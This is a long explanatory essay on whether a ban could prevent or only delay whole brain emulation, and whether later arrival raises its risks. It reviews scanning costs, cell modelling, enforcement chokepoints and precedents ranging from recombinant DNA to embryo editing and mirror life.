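# Whether whole brain emulation can be prevented or only delayed, and whether later arrival makes it more or less dangerous

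## What whole brain emulation is and why its timing is disputed

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Technicians would scan the brain in enough detail to record its structure, and a computer would then run a model that behaves as the original would, with the same memories and temperament. Each running copy of the model is called an emulation, or an "em" in the economist Robin Hanson's term. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated a person or any other animal. The idea has had a technical programme since 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, researchers at the University of Oxford, published a roadmap for it. There is also a smaller debate about whether the world would be better off getting emulation soon, late or never.

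*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field's progress since that roadmap, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by going through the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

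The survey team counts a model as "whole" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. Their web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), requires 95% of the neurons and 95% of the volume. No recording of a living brain reaches either threshold, so the difference hardly matters yet. More importantly, their definition covers a model of a generic human brain as well as a copy of a particular person's.

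### Scanning, cell models and computing power

A scan that yields a connectome, the complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, destroys the brain. Technicians chemically preserve the dead tissue, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a polymer gel until a light microscope can resolve synapses, the junctions between neurons. It also lets dyes mark particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, in the 1980s, to roughly $100 in recent work on small animals. Schons, the survey's project lead, calculates in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the cost per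 neuron would have to fall to one cent for a human connectome to cost a billion dollars.

Wiring alone does not determine how strongly a synapse acts, how readily a neuron fires, or how either changes with use, so an emulation also needs a cell model, which is a set of rules for these behaviours. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, explain why the rules are hard to find. Many different settings of a model's hidden parameters reproduce the same recorded activity, so more recording does not by itself reveal the right one, and synapses that look alike under the microscope can behave differently. They propose training a machine-learning system to predict electrical behaviour from structure, using pieces of tissue for which researchers have both measured the behaviour and imaged the structure with molecular labels. The training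 data do not exist at anything near the necessary scale, which they put at hundreds of classes of synapse and cell, each under several kinds of disturbance. They suggest the retina as a first test, since its inputs and outputs are well understood, and accept that failure there would end the programme.

The 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second. The range is so wide because nobody knew, or knows now, how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. Assuming fairly simple neurons, a survey by Zanichelli and colleagues estimates about 10^19 operations per second and one to three petabytes of working memory. Schons translates this into about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, gives 10,000 to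 40,000 chips of the H100 class. The agreement between the two figures is weak confirmation, because the memo starts from the survey's numbers. Both figures imply a large data centre of a kind that AI companies already own, where storing and moving the data would be more of a bottleneck than the arithmetic.

Running a copy of a person requires a brain scan, cell models and enough computing power. Even a perfect scan only captures the brain at one moment, so cell models are needed to simulate how its activity changes. The best cell models still describe neurons in general, and only a scan can provide the details of a particular person's brain. With too little computing power, the copy would run too slowly to be useful or would not fit in memory.

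The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how long one missing piece can delay emulation. Researchers published the wiring of its 300 neurons in 1986, in a map combined from several animals, and Schons estimates that a single chip of that decade could have run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. A usable scan and enough computing power have therefore been available, more or less, for forty years, but there is still no faithful emulation of the worm, mainly because nobody has the data to set the parameters of its cells. The first human emulation will likewise have to wait for the slowest of the three technologies, and by then the other two may be far ahead. Much of the dispute about timing is over which technology will be slowest.

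### Where the science stands in 2026

The table draws on Zanichelli and colleagues and on Schons. Zebrafish work is moving fastest, and Schons expected a full connectome of the fish in 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recording of live activity | A leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, in about ten individuals | About half the neurons, for minutes | 136 neurons in a simulated body |
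| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80% of the brain, slowly | Separate circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, male and female | Whole brain, but not cell by cell | About 127,400 very simple neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons | A patch of visual cortex, about 52,000 detailed neurons |
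| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, about a millionth of the brain | About 100 neurons at once from one probe | 86 billion simple neurons with guessed wiring |

The worm model, BAAIWorm, came out in 2024. It couples a nervous system to a body and a fluid environment, and the virtual worm crawls in a realistic zigzag. Its builders checked their single-neuron models against recordings from five representative neurons and derived the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. The model does not learn and is not a copy of any one worm.

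The fruit fly has given the most encouraging result so far. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues took the fly's connectome, gave every neuron the same simple firing rule, and left one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse, which they kept the same across the whole brain. They tuned it on the fly's response to sugar and then tested the model on feeding and grooming, where it got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. That is a lot to get from wiring and one parameter, but the test was narrow. The virtual neurons fire only when stimulated, and the model has no direct electrical junctions between cells, almost none of the brain's slower chemical signalling, and no flight, courtship or learning. Shiu also co-wrote the survey and holds equity in a company, Eon Systems, so the survey's favourable account of his model is not independent.

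The only simulation at human scale was more a test of computers than of neuroscience. A team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, though MRI is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

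The biggest gap in this work is learning. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal, which takes milliseconds. But synapses also strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and whole connections grow and disappear over days and weeks, through molecular processes that no current model captures. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes most existing work as a "frozen-weights" approximation, which might produce plausible behaviour for seconds or minutes but not longer. Measurement is part of the obstacle, because any microscope sharp enough to show the relevant changes throughout a brain destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot scan the same brain again to see what changed. The survey's estimates of computing power also leave out long-term change, so an emulation built to that specification could not form new memories. The memo suggests,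 as informed guesswork, that if the rules for change were slightly wrong, the copy would be recognisably the same person but altered in mood, learning and personality, much as long-term drug use alters people. An emulation that forgot every conversation would make a poor worker or soldier, so most of what people fear from the technology presupposes that someone has solved the problem of learning.

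*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the survey team's short summary, projects that emulations of brains with under a million neurons will arrive within the decade and cost a few hundred million dollars at most. In his essay, Schons puts that step three to eight years away, given an investment of about $100 million. If it succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the mouse could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, while the human brain could take another 20 to 50 years, possibly until the end of the century. He doubts that AI will shorten the wait by much, because work on tissue can go only as fast as the chemistry allows.

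The cost estimates are also uncertain. Schons's extrapolation puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion at today's prices, which is more than he allows for the entire emulation, so his forecast depends on prices continuing to fall. The LessWrong memo estimates that scanning a human brain by expansion microscopy would cost about $4 billion, but this assumes pairing fast microscopes with a method of preparing tissue that nobody has yet used with them at the necessary resolution.

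An article on the State of Brain Emulation Report website discusses the sceptics' complaint that there is "still no convincing digital worm", and recalls that the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, found several of its goals harder than expected. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, the Allen Institute nonetheless calls human emulation a matter of when, not if, and probably a few decades off. One of the institute's scientists co-wrote the survey, so the two sources are not independent. Changes in funding could make any of these dates earlier or later, since the field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

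Schons forecasts a generic human brain, assembled from data on many individuals. He treats copying one person, with memories and character intact, as a more speculative step. The late 2040s is therefore an optimistic date for something short of whole brain emulation in the full sense, which also complicates using these forecasts in arguments about danger.

### What people fear, and the two questions

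Five dangers recur in the argument about timing.

- Workers whom an owner can copy like files could displace human labour, and upset the balance between states, faster than institutions can adjust.
- A government, company or faction that controlled the first emulations could multiply its most capable loyalists and use them to seize power.
- A thief who copied the file would have the person, and could run, interrogate or enslave any number of copies in secret.
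- Emulations might suffer, and a reader of Schons's essay at Asimov Press has already asked whether any copy good enough for experiments is owed the protections of a human being.
- Research towards emulation could teach AI developers a few of the brain's tricks without its character, and an AI built that way might be very unlike humans, as *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out.

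Someone alarmed by this list might want to stop the technology, so the first question is whether a serious effort could keep human emulation from ever being built or could only delay it. Prevention would have to hold in every country able to do the work, for as long as anyone remembers how. Delay means that the first human emulation runs in, say, 2080 instead of 2050. The two require different evidence, because a ban that held for thirty years would succeed as a delay, but we might learn very little from it about whether prevention is possible.

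The second question is whether, if emulation arrives anyway, a later arrival makes catastrophe more or less likely. "Later" can mean two things, which arguments often conflate. It can mean that more years pass, in which chips improve, laws change and AI advances, or it can mean that the discoveries come in a different order. Suppose the first emulation runs in 2070 in two different worlds. In one, the cell models were ready by 2050, and everyone waited twenty years for faster microscopes. In the other, laboratories had been storing scans of human brains for decades and were waiting for cell models. The two worlds would differ in which people, and how many, could be emulated in the first month. Policies can change the order of discoveries because they seldom delay everything equally; a moratorium on scanning human brains, for example, would not slow chip development.

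*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) gives the best-known answer to the second question. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, and Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, asked whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether any policy could make it safer. They concluded that the risk probably depends on the order of the research leading up to emulation and that, broadly speaking, earlier arrival appears safer because processors would be slower, making the impact more gradual. If they are right, a ban that only delays emulation could be more dangerous than no ban.

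## Why a ban would probably postpone emulation rather than prevent it

The argument that a ban would delay emulation without preventing it has four premises. First, medicine, neuroscience and the computer industry will keep developing what emulation needs even if emulation itself is banned. Second, emulation would be valuable enough to tempt many governments, companies and private groups under no common authority. Third, the work will get cheaper while the ban is in place. Fourth, one successful defector is enough for prevention to fail. Most of this is convincing, but the rewards are less certain than people usually assume, and the argument doesn't establish how long the delay would be.

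### Research that would continue under a ban

Almost everything emulation needs is also used for other purposes. Biologists use expansion microscopy on many kinds of tissue, drug companies grow human neurons in dishes to test compounds, and AI companies buy the chips that emulations would run on. A government could ban the last step, running a model of a human brain, but to stop the earlier steps it would also have to give up much of its research on dementia and epilepsy.

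Even a complete map of a human brain has supporters who do not want to emulate anyone. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research institute Astera, would like a rough human connectome by about 2040, or by 2050 or later if money is short. He hopes to learn how certain groups of neurons produce innate drives such as compassion, so that engineers could give an AI similar drives. A ban on emulation that exempted his project would still permit one of the most expensive parts of emulating a brain.

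LessWrong's reference page *Whole Brain Emulation* reports some enthusiasts' claim that trends such as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, make emulation inevitable. The forty-year wait for a faithful emulation of a roundworm is a good reason to doubt this.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the mathematical theory of AI safety, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in the 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. He guesses that emulation is so difficult that ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce even partial brain emulations soon. Only a project aimed at emulation would collect the missing data. If he is right, banning such projects could greatly slow the field, even as microscopes and chips kept improving.

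It is hard to tell which projects those are. Netholabs, for example, is assembling large datasets of brain activity and behaviour. Christian Larsen, a fundraiser and technologist there, describes the data as essential for setting the parameters of emulations and as a basis for AI models trained on brains and behaviour. Under a ban, a group like this could drop the first purpose from its website and carry on with the second.

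### Who would want to break it

The usual temptations to develop emulation are labour, military advantage and longer life. An employer could copy a good worker, an army could copy a trusted officer, and a dying person might hope to go on living as software.

Demand for labour may be a weak motive for breaking a ban. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that running one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, for at most about five times human speed. That makes the work tens to hundreds of times as expensive as hiring a person, and a far larger multiple of the cost of using AI. Chips will get cheaper, but AI runs on the same chips, so the paper argues that emulations will probably never compete for ordinary intellectual work. If so, no company would break the law to employ emulated clerks. A government might still want copies of officers it trusted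 more than any machine, but the paper argues that it is far from obvious that an emulated human would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI.

The desire for longer life is a more durable motive, because an AI cannot replace a particular person. Someone who hopes to survive death will not judge the price of an emulation by the value of its work. The world has thousands of billionaires living under many different governments, and a small country might profit from hosting one who was determined to be emulated. But customers would have to trust that the copy preserved who they were. An early emulation with altered moods and a faulty memory would put most people off, so the strength of this motive depends on how accurately scientists learn to model cells.

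### The technological completion conjecture

The postponement argument is a special case of a broader claim about technology, which Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". By a possible technology he means one consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

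The argument is that funding priorities affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. Suppose every funding agency neglects some technology. Instruments and scientific understanding still improve, and eventually even a tiny effort can develop the technology, or somebody reaches the same capability by an indirect route. For emulation, this means a ban has to stop smaller and smaller efforts as time passes.

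Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort ever produces it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while the rest of science continues. The conjecture also does not cover a world in which research stops. *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives a looser version in which humanity eventually obtains every capability that physics allows. This version drops Bostrom's restriction to important basic capabilities and is much harder to believe.

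The restriction matters here because the conjecture is about capabilities, and emulation is one technology for obtaining several of them. AI may supply cheap intellectual labour, for example, in which case the conjecture would come true for that capability even if nobody ever emulated a person. But there is no foreseeable substitute for emulation as a way to continue a particular person's life as software. Bostrom also points out that a capability may be obtained and never used. A civilisation could know how to run human emulations and choose not to, which would count as prevention for someone who fears them.

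Bostrom had made a more practical argument in 2002: preventing a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible when the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and the technology needs neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. He added that breaches of a ban are tolerable for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy ozone, but could be fatal for others, such as self-replicating machines. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reproduces and criticises the passage.

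Emulation does not meet all of those conditions at present, because scanning a human brain would need something very like a large industrial plant. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He notes that locks on a house are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. He also argues that a technology's commercial potential can change. In his view, public opposition to nuclear power plausibly stopped or long delayed some kinds of reactor by making them too expensive to develop, without any direct prohibition. A government could likewise use licences, liability and reluctant insurers to make emulation too expensive for everyone except the billionaire's clinic. Nielsen's examples support the possibility of long delays in particular places, but they do not show that a technology many people want can be prevented everywhere for good.

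### What a ban could control

Inspectors looking for a secret emulation project would do best to start by looking for microscopes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year by expansion microscopy would take about 16,000 microscopes. Their components would cost $1–2 billion, while finished instruments at today's prices would cost the $4 billion mentioned earlier. The laboratory work would take 1,000 to 2,000 people, and making the microscopes might bring the total to 4,000, about as many as work in a large factory. The author made these rough calculations with the help of the AI model Claude, and they rest on the same untested assumption as the $4 billion figure.

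A project of that size would be hard to hide. According to an appendix to the memo, the world now makes only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds each year, so an order for 16,000 would exceed several decades of production. Laser and camera suppliers would notice, and so would the neighbours. The tissue itself would take up little room. The appendix gives the volume of gel in process at any one time as 25 to 30 cubic metres, but this looks like a slip. A one-millimetre cube of brain that swells sixteenfold in each dimension is 1.6 centimetres across, so the 6,500 cubes in process would fill about 27 litres.

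Slower work, better optics and more automation could each make such a project less conspicuous. A group willing to take ten years would need 1,600 microscopes rather than the 16,000 needed to finish in one, at a tenth of the initial outlay, though the microscopes would wear out and need replacing along the way. Better optics would help more. The estimate of 16,000 is already based on a camera system 56 times as fast as the one in the best current demonstration. With that current system, finishing in a year would take about 900,000 microscopes. One more improvement of the same size would bring the number below 300, which a single research institute could house. Automation would shrink the workforce. In the best-known reconstruction of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting the computer's tracing of each neuron. At that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion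 hours, which no secret project could manage, but tracing software is improving quickly for reasons unrelated to emulation.

Much of the rehearsal would also be legal. According to the memo, any sensible team would scan at least one whole mouse brain before risking a human one. A mouse brain is about 2,400 times smaller, so by the same arithmetic, scanning one would take about seven microscopes running for a year. A laboratory could practise every step at this smaller scale without breaking a ban on human emulation.

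A ban that targeted microscopes would also push people towards other methods. One uses X-rays to image fixed tissue without slicing it, but it needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, and at present speeds would take millions of years to image a human brain. Another uses a virus to give each neuron in a living brain a genetic barcode, then reads the connections with DNA sequencers. This would bypass controls on microscopes, but it has never produced a dense map of a whole brain. According to the memo, neither method is close to practical.

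Brain tissue looks easier to control, since most countries already regulate the use of human remains. A licensing system could keep universities and hospitals from scanning whole brains. It would do less to stop a private group, which needs only one brain and might have a willing donor. Chemically fixed tissue also lasts, so a group could store a donor's brain while the rules were strict and scan it after they loosened.

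Scan data are easiest to control at the start. A scan at ten-nanometre resolution would produce about 10^21 bytes of images, enough to fill tens of millions of large hard drives, and few organisations could store it unnoticed. The finished wiring diagram would take up only about two petabytes, or a hundred such drives. Cell models are even harder to contain. According to the memo, finding the rules by which neurons change will probably be closer to a single expense for the whole field than a cost for each new brain, because most differences between people are in their wiring. A million laboratory measurements would cost roughly $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. Once somebody has published the rules, no later ban can withdraw them. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend developing emulation through open science and open-source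 software, for security reasons. If researchers followed that advice, most of the knowledge would already be in circulation before any later ban.

For now, governments could restrict emulation by controlling access to computers. Nielsen points to ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China, and he guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. A coalition that controlled chips could, in principle, demand to know what runs on every large cluster. But nobody could tell an emulation's data centre from an AI company's from the outside, so inspectors would have to examine the software, which would be possible only if AI companies had already accepted a great deal of intrusion.

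The small number of specialists may be the ban's best protection in its early years. Most of the field's few hundred researchers probably know one another's work, and a secret project would have to recruit some of them. A professional norm could discourage most of them from joining, and any of them could reveal the project. But it would be hard to decide whom the norm covers. Benson-Tilsen's essay defines emulation research as any research that helps people reproduce in a computer the workings that make humans intelligent. A rule based on that definition would cover a good deal of ordinary neuroscience. If the rule covered only people who say they want to emulate brains, researchers could easily comply by not stating that aim and still do the same work.

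### How long a ban might last

A ban that faces the same risk of failure every year will eventually fail, however small the risk. Let h be the chance that the ban fails in a given year, provided that it has held until then. If h stays constant, the probability that the ban lasts T years is exp(−hT), which approaches zero as T grows. With h at 2%, the ban would last 50 years on average, with a 37% chance of lasting 50 years and a 14% chance of lasting 100.

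The combined risk could reach 2% a year even if each country were very unlikely to defect successfully. Twenty countries able to do the work, each with a one in a thousand chance of defecting successfully in a given year, would be enough to produce almost exactly that figure. This assumes that their decisions are independent, which they would not be. A government that suspected a rival of cheating would be more likely to cheat itself, and one that saw a rival caught and punished would be less likely to.

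The formula has an exception if the ban's yearly chance of failure shrinks over time. If that chance starts at h0 and shrinks at a steady rate k, the risks over all future years add up to a finite total, h0/k, and the probability that the ban lasts forever is exp(−h0/k). With h0 at 2% and k at 5%, which halves the yearly chance of failure about every fourteen years, the ban has a 67% chance of never failing. If k is only 1%, it has a 14% chance.

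The table compares these cases with one in which the risk rises by 3% a year as the technology gets cheaper. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for emulation.

| Yearly chance of failure | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 37% | 14% | 0% |
| Starts at 2%, shrinks by 5% a year | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| Starts at 2%, grows by 3% a year | 10% | Less than 0.001% | 0% |

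If costs fall as assumed, the bottom row probably applies. For the middle row to apply, enforcement would have to keep improving faster than the technology gets cheaper, indefinitely. This could happen if a taboo grew stronger with each generation, or if inspectors gained powers they lack today. But the ban would still fail eventually if the risk shrank and then levelled off above zero. At 0.1% a year, it might last for many centuries, which most people alive now would consider a success.

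These formulas should count time only from the point when somebody could succeed at whole brain emulation. Even on Schons's optimistic forecast, that will not be before the late 2040s, so a ban adopted today would probably hold for its first twenty years whether or not anyone enforced it. Those years would therefore provide no evidence about h, although the ban's supporters might take them as proof that it worked.

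### How far treaties and stigma can stretch a delay

In the comments under Benson-Tilsen's essay, he and Byrnes argued about how long people can hold back research they consider dangerous. They were discussing research towards AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans do. Their disagreement only partly applies to emulation.

Benson-Tilsen thought that a combination of international treaty, professional and academic norms, social stigma and public agreement could plausibly delay AGI significantly. He accepted that nobody can stop people from having ideas, but he thought a society could slow the field considerably by making researchers afraid to share their ideas and guilty about working on them. He did not claim that this would last anywhere near forever, or that nothing would leak.

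Byrnes agreed that people can lengthen the wait at the margin, but not forever, which he thought would require shutting down basic AI-related research everywhere on Earth. He considered the degree of social pressure that Benson-Tilsen described extraordinarily unlikely. People had warned about dangerous AI since Alan Turing's time, he said, and almost nobody cared until it seemed close. He argued that even now the public is receptive only to narrow restrictions on the kind of AI it can see coming. Researchers trying out new approaches on a small scale can tell themselves and others that their work promotes safety, and he believed that most of them are sincere. He did not expect any regulator to police people who experiment with toy models and publish the results.

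They did not settle how many years stigma could delay emulation. Their agreement is more useful for the question of prevention, because neither thought a restriction could be permanent, including the one who favoured it.

Byrnes's objection applies with less force to emulation than to AGI, because a person with a laptop cannot scan a brain. For some decades at least, a human scan would need a large staff and a building full of instruments, which a regulator could inspect. His objection does apply to cell models, because much of that work consists of small experiments and theory, the researchers have respectable medical reasons for doing it, and the results are shared as papers and code. So a serious ban would probably hold back scanning more than knowledge of how neurons work. His point about public attention is also a reason to doubt that a ban would come early. If people respond only to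 dangers that look close, support for a ban on emulation will be weakest now, when the shortage of specialists and microscopes would make it easiest to enforce.

### What would make prevention permanent

The only permanent solution that governments could deliberately build is a lasting world authority able to inspect every laboratory and data centre. As the equipment for emulation shrank from the size of a factory to the size of a room, the authority's surveillance would have to become more intrusive. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk. Nielsen expects that by default it will increase risk, since many people see it as a tool of tyranny. The authority would also have to resist using emulation itself. Its staff would know how to recognise an emulation project, and therefore roughly how to run one, and no outside body would inspect them.

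People might instead lose interest. If AI does the work more cheaply and medicine offers other ways to live longer, the remaining demand could be too small to pay for a scan. The same could happen if later generations came to regard copying a person as most people now regard slavery. Either case would fit the second of Bostrom's exceptions, a technology that people could develop but never do. The lack of interest would have to last, however, because the cost of emulating even one person who still wanted it would keep falling.

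Emulation might also turn out to be impossible, or too difficult to achieve in practice. The State of Brain Emulation Report, in a passage quoted in Benson-Tilsen's essay, says that recordings of human brain activity at the level of single cells will "likely remain permanently out of reach", for physical and ethical reasons. If a faithful copy of a person requires such recordings, probably nobody will ever make one. The report proposes instead to predict each cell's behaviour from its structure, but it is not yet known whether this works in humans. If it does not, emulation would never arrive, and a ban would have made no difference.

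Finally, civilisation could collapse and research could stop, in which case the conjecture would not apply. Even this might only postpone emulation. Bostrom distinguishes extinction from recurrent collapse, in which societies repeatedly fall and recover, and a society that recovered would eventually build microscopes again.

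## What past bans and moratoria show

Scientists and governments have tried to hold back several technologies they feared. The results provide a rough test of two premises of the postponement argument: that somebody eventually breaks a ban, and that one breach is enough to defeat it.

### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of genetic experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg's group could not enforce the request, but there were no known violations in the seven months it lasted. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced the pause with safety rules graded by the estimated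 danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and later relaxed them when the feared accidents did not happen.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept prohibitions when they are not sure they can contain a new danger. That is fair, but these scientists gave up very little, because they expected to resume their work soon and nobody proposed to prevent genetic engineering altogether. The rules that followed were broken within a few years. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy with recombinant genes without his university's approval. He lost research grants as a result.

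Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within a year the Council of Europe had opened a treaty against cloning human beings, and dozens of countries later banned it. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States still has no federal law against human cloning. A company linked to a UFO religion claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never provided evidence. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person in the 29 years since Dolly was announced.

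Law is probably only part of the reason that people haven't been cloned. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. When a laboratory in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, it put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. Trying this with women would cause a great many miscarriages, and few people want a child who is somebody's genetic copy. Infertile couples also have other ways to have children. The case shows that a taboo backed by some law can hold for decades when demand is weak.

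### Edited embryos

The ban on making babies from edited embryos failed much sooner. Changes to an embryo's DNA are heritable, meaning the person who grows from it can pass them on. Scientists first edited human cells with CRISPR, which made such changes easy, around the start of 2013. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines forbade this, but no criminal law specifically covered it, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. He spent three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime.

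He Jiankui's experiment needed little more than a fertility clinic and a small team, and the public learned of it only after the twins were born. But nobody has publicly repeated the breach in the eight years since. The punishment must have discouraged some people. The experiment also offered the parents very little, since clinics already had a safe way for an HIV-positive father to have healthy children.

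The pressure now comes from companies. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes how three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering pregnancies with edited embryos in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders quarrelled, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Research is also advancing, and in June 2026 *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

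Origin says it plans to get the law changed. Congress has long barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments with edited embryos, and according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie hopes her laboratory's data will persuade Congress to lift the ban. One couple NPR interviewed carry an inherited cancer syndrome. Several rounds of IVF gave them only one healthy embryo, and they lost that pregnancy. They have since donated three affected embryos to Origin and invested in the company. Embryo screening is a good substitute for editing for most families, but the few it doesn't help can be very determined to make editing available.

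Companies can also avoid a ban by working in another country. The embryo-editing company Preventive has raised $30 million, and *Otroci po naročilu*, an article on the Slovene parenting site Bibaleze, relays press reports that the company was considering working in the United Arab Emirates. Its founder says it is doing only preclinical research and has no present plans to implant an embryo. The bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR she fears "genome-editing tourism".

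Japan already prohibited the reproductive use of edited embryos but had no penalty for implanting one. The Ukrainian outlet UA.News reports in *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному* that a law of 17 July 2026 adds criminal penalties from July 2027 and keeps basic research legal under ministerial supervision. Tsutomu Sawai of Hiroshima University, who welcomed the law, says that better safety data or a change in ethical views could justify revising it. So the ban could end without anyone breaking it if its supporters came to think the technology safe.

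Benson-Tilsen wants to slow dangerous AI through stigma and treaties but, according to Undark's article, also co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human genetic engineering. People who want to hold back one technology often want to speed up another. A coalition against emulation would therefore have to hold together people who disagree about other technologies.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

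The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and was one of the three governments that kept the official text. As the treaty was coming into force, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories and drug factories that worked on turning plague, smallpox and anthrax into weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

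In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The next year the United States said it suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The convention had no inspectors to settle the matter. The scale of the Soviet weapons programme became clear only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed and ordered it to stop. Foreign inspectors visited some civilian sites but never got into the main military laboratories. Since 2021 the US State Department has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

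Even a brain-scanning project that needed 4,000 people might be hidden. The Soviet bioweapons programme was several times larger and ran for almost twenty years. A closed society and a plausible cover in vaccines and medicines helped conceal it, and brain research would be just as good a cover for emulation. Other countries' suspicions did not stop the programme, because none of them was willing or able to force its way into the laboratories. A ban on emulation would face the same difficulty with any nuclear power that decided to cheat.

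### Mirror life

The current campaign to prevent mirror life is the closest parallel to banning emulation today, because nobody can yet create either. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacterial populations might not attack it.

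In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms, and published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had counted creating such organisms among their own long-term goals but changed their minds while studying the dangers. The group thought the ability to create one was at least a decade away. Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimated ten to thirty years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research institute RAND.

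Official responses to the threat of mirror organisms have been quick but partial. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks extraordinarily high, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a global moratorium. In July the United States prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The Straits Times points out that no binding global prohibition exists and that much privately funded work falls outside rules on public funding.

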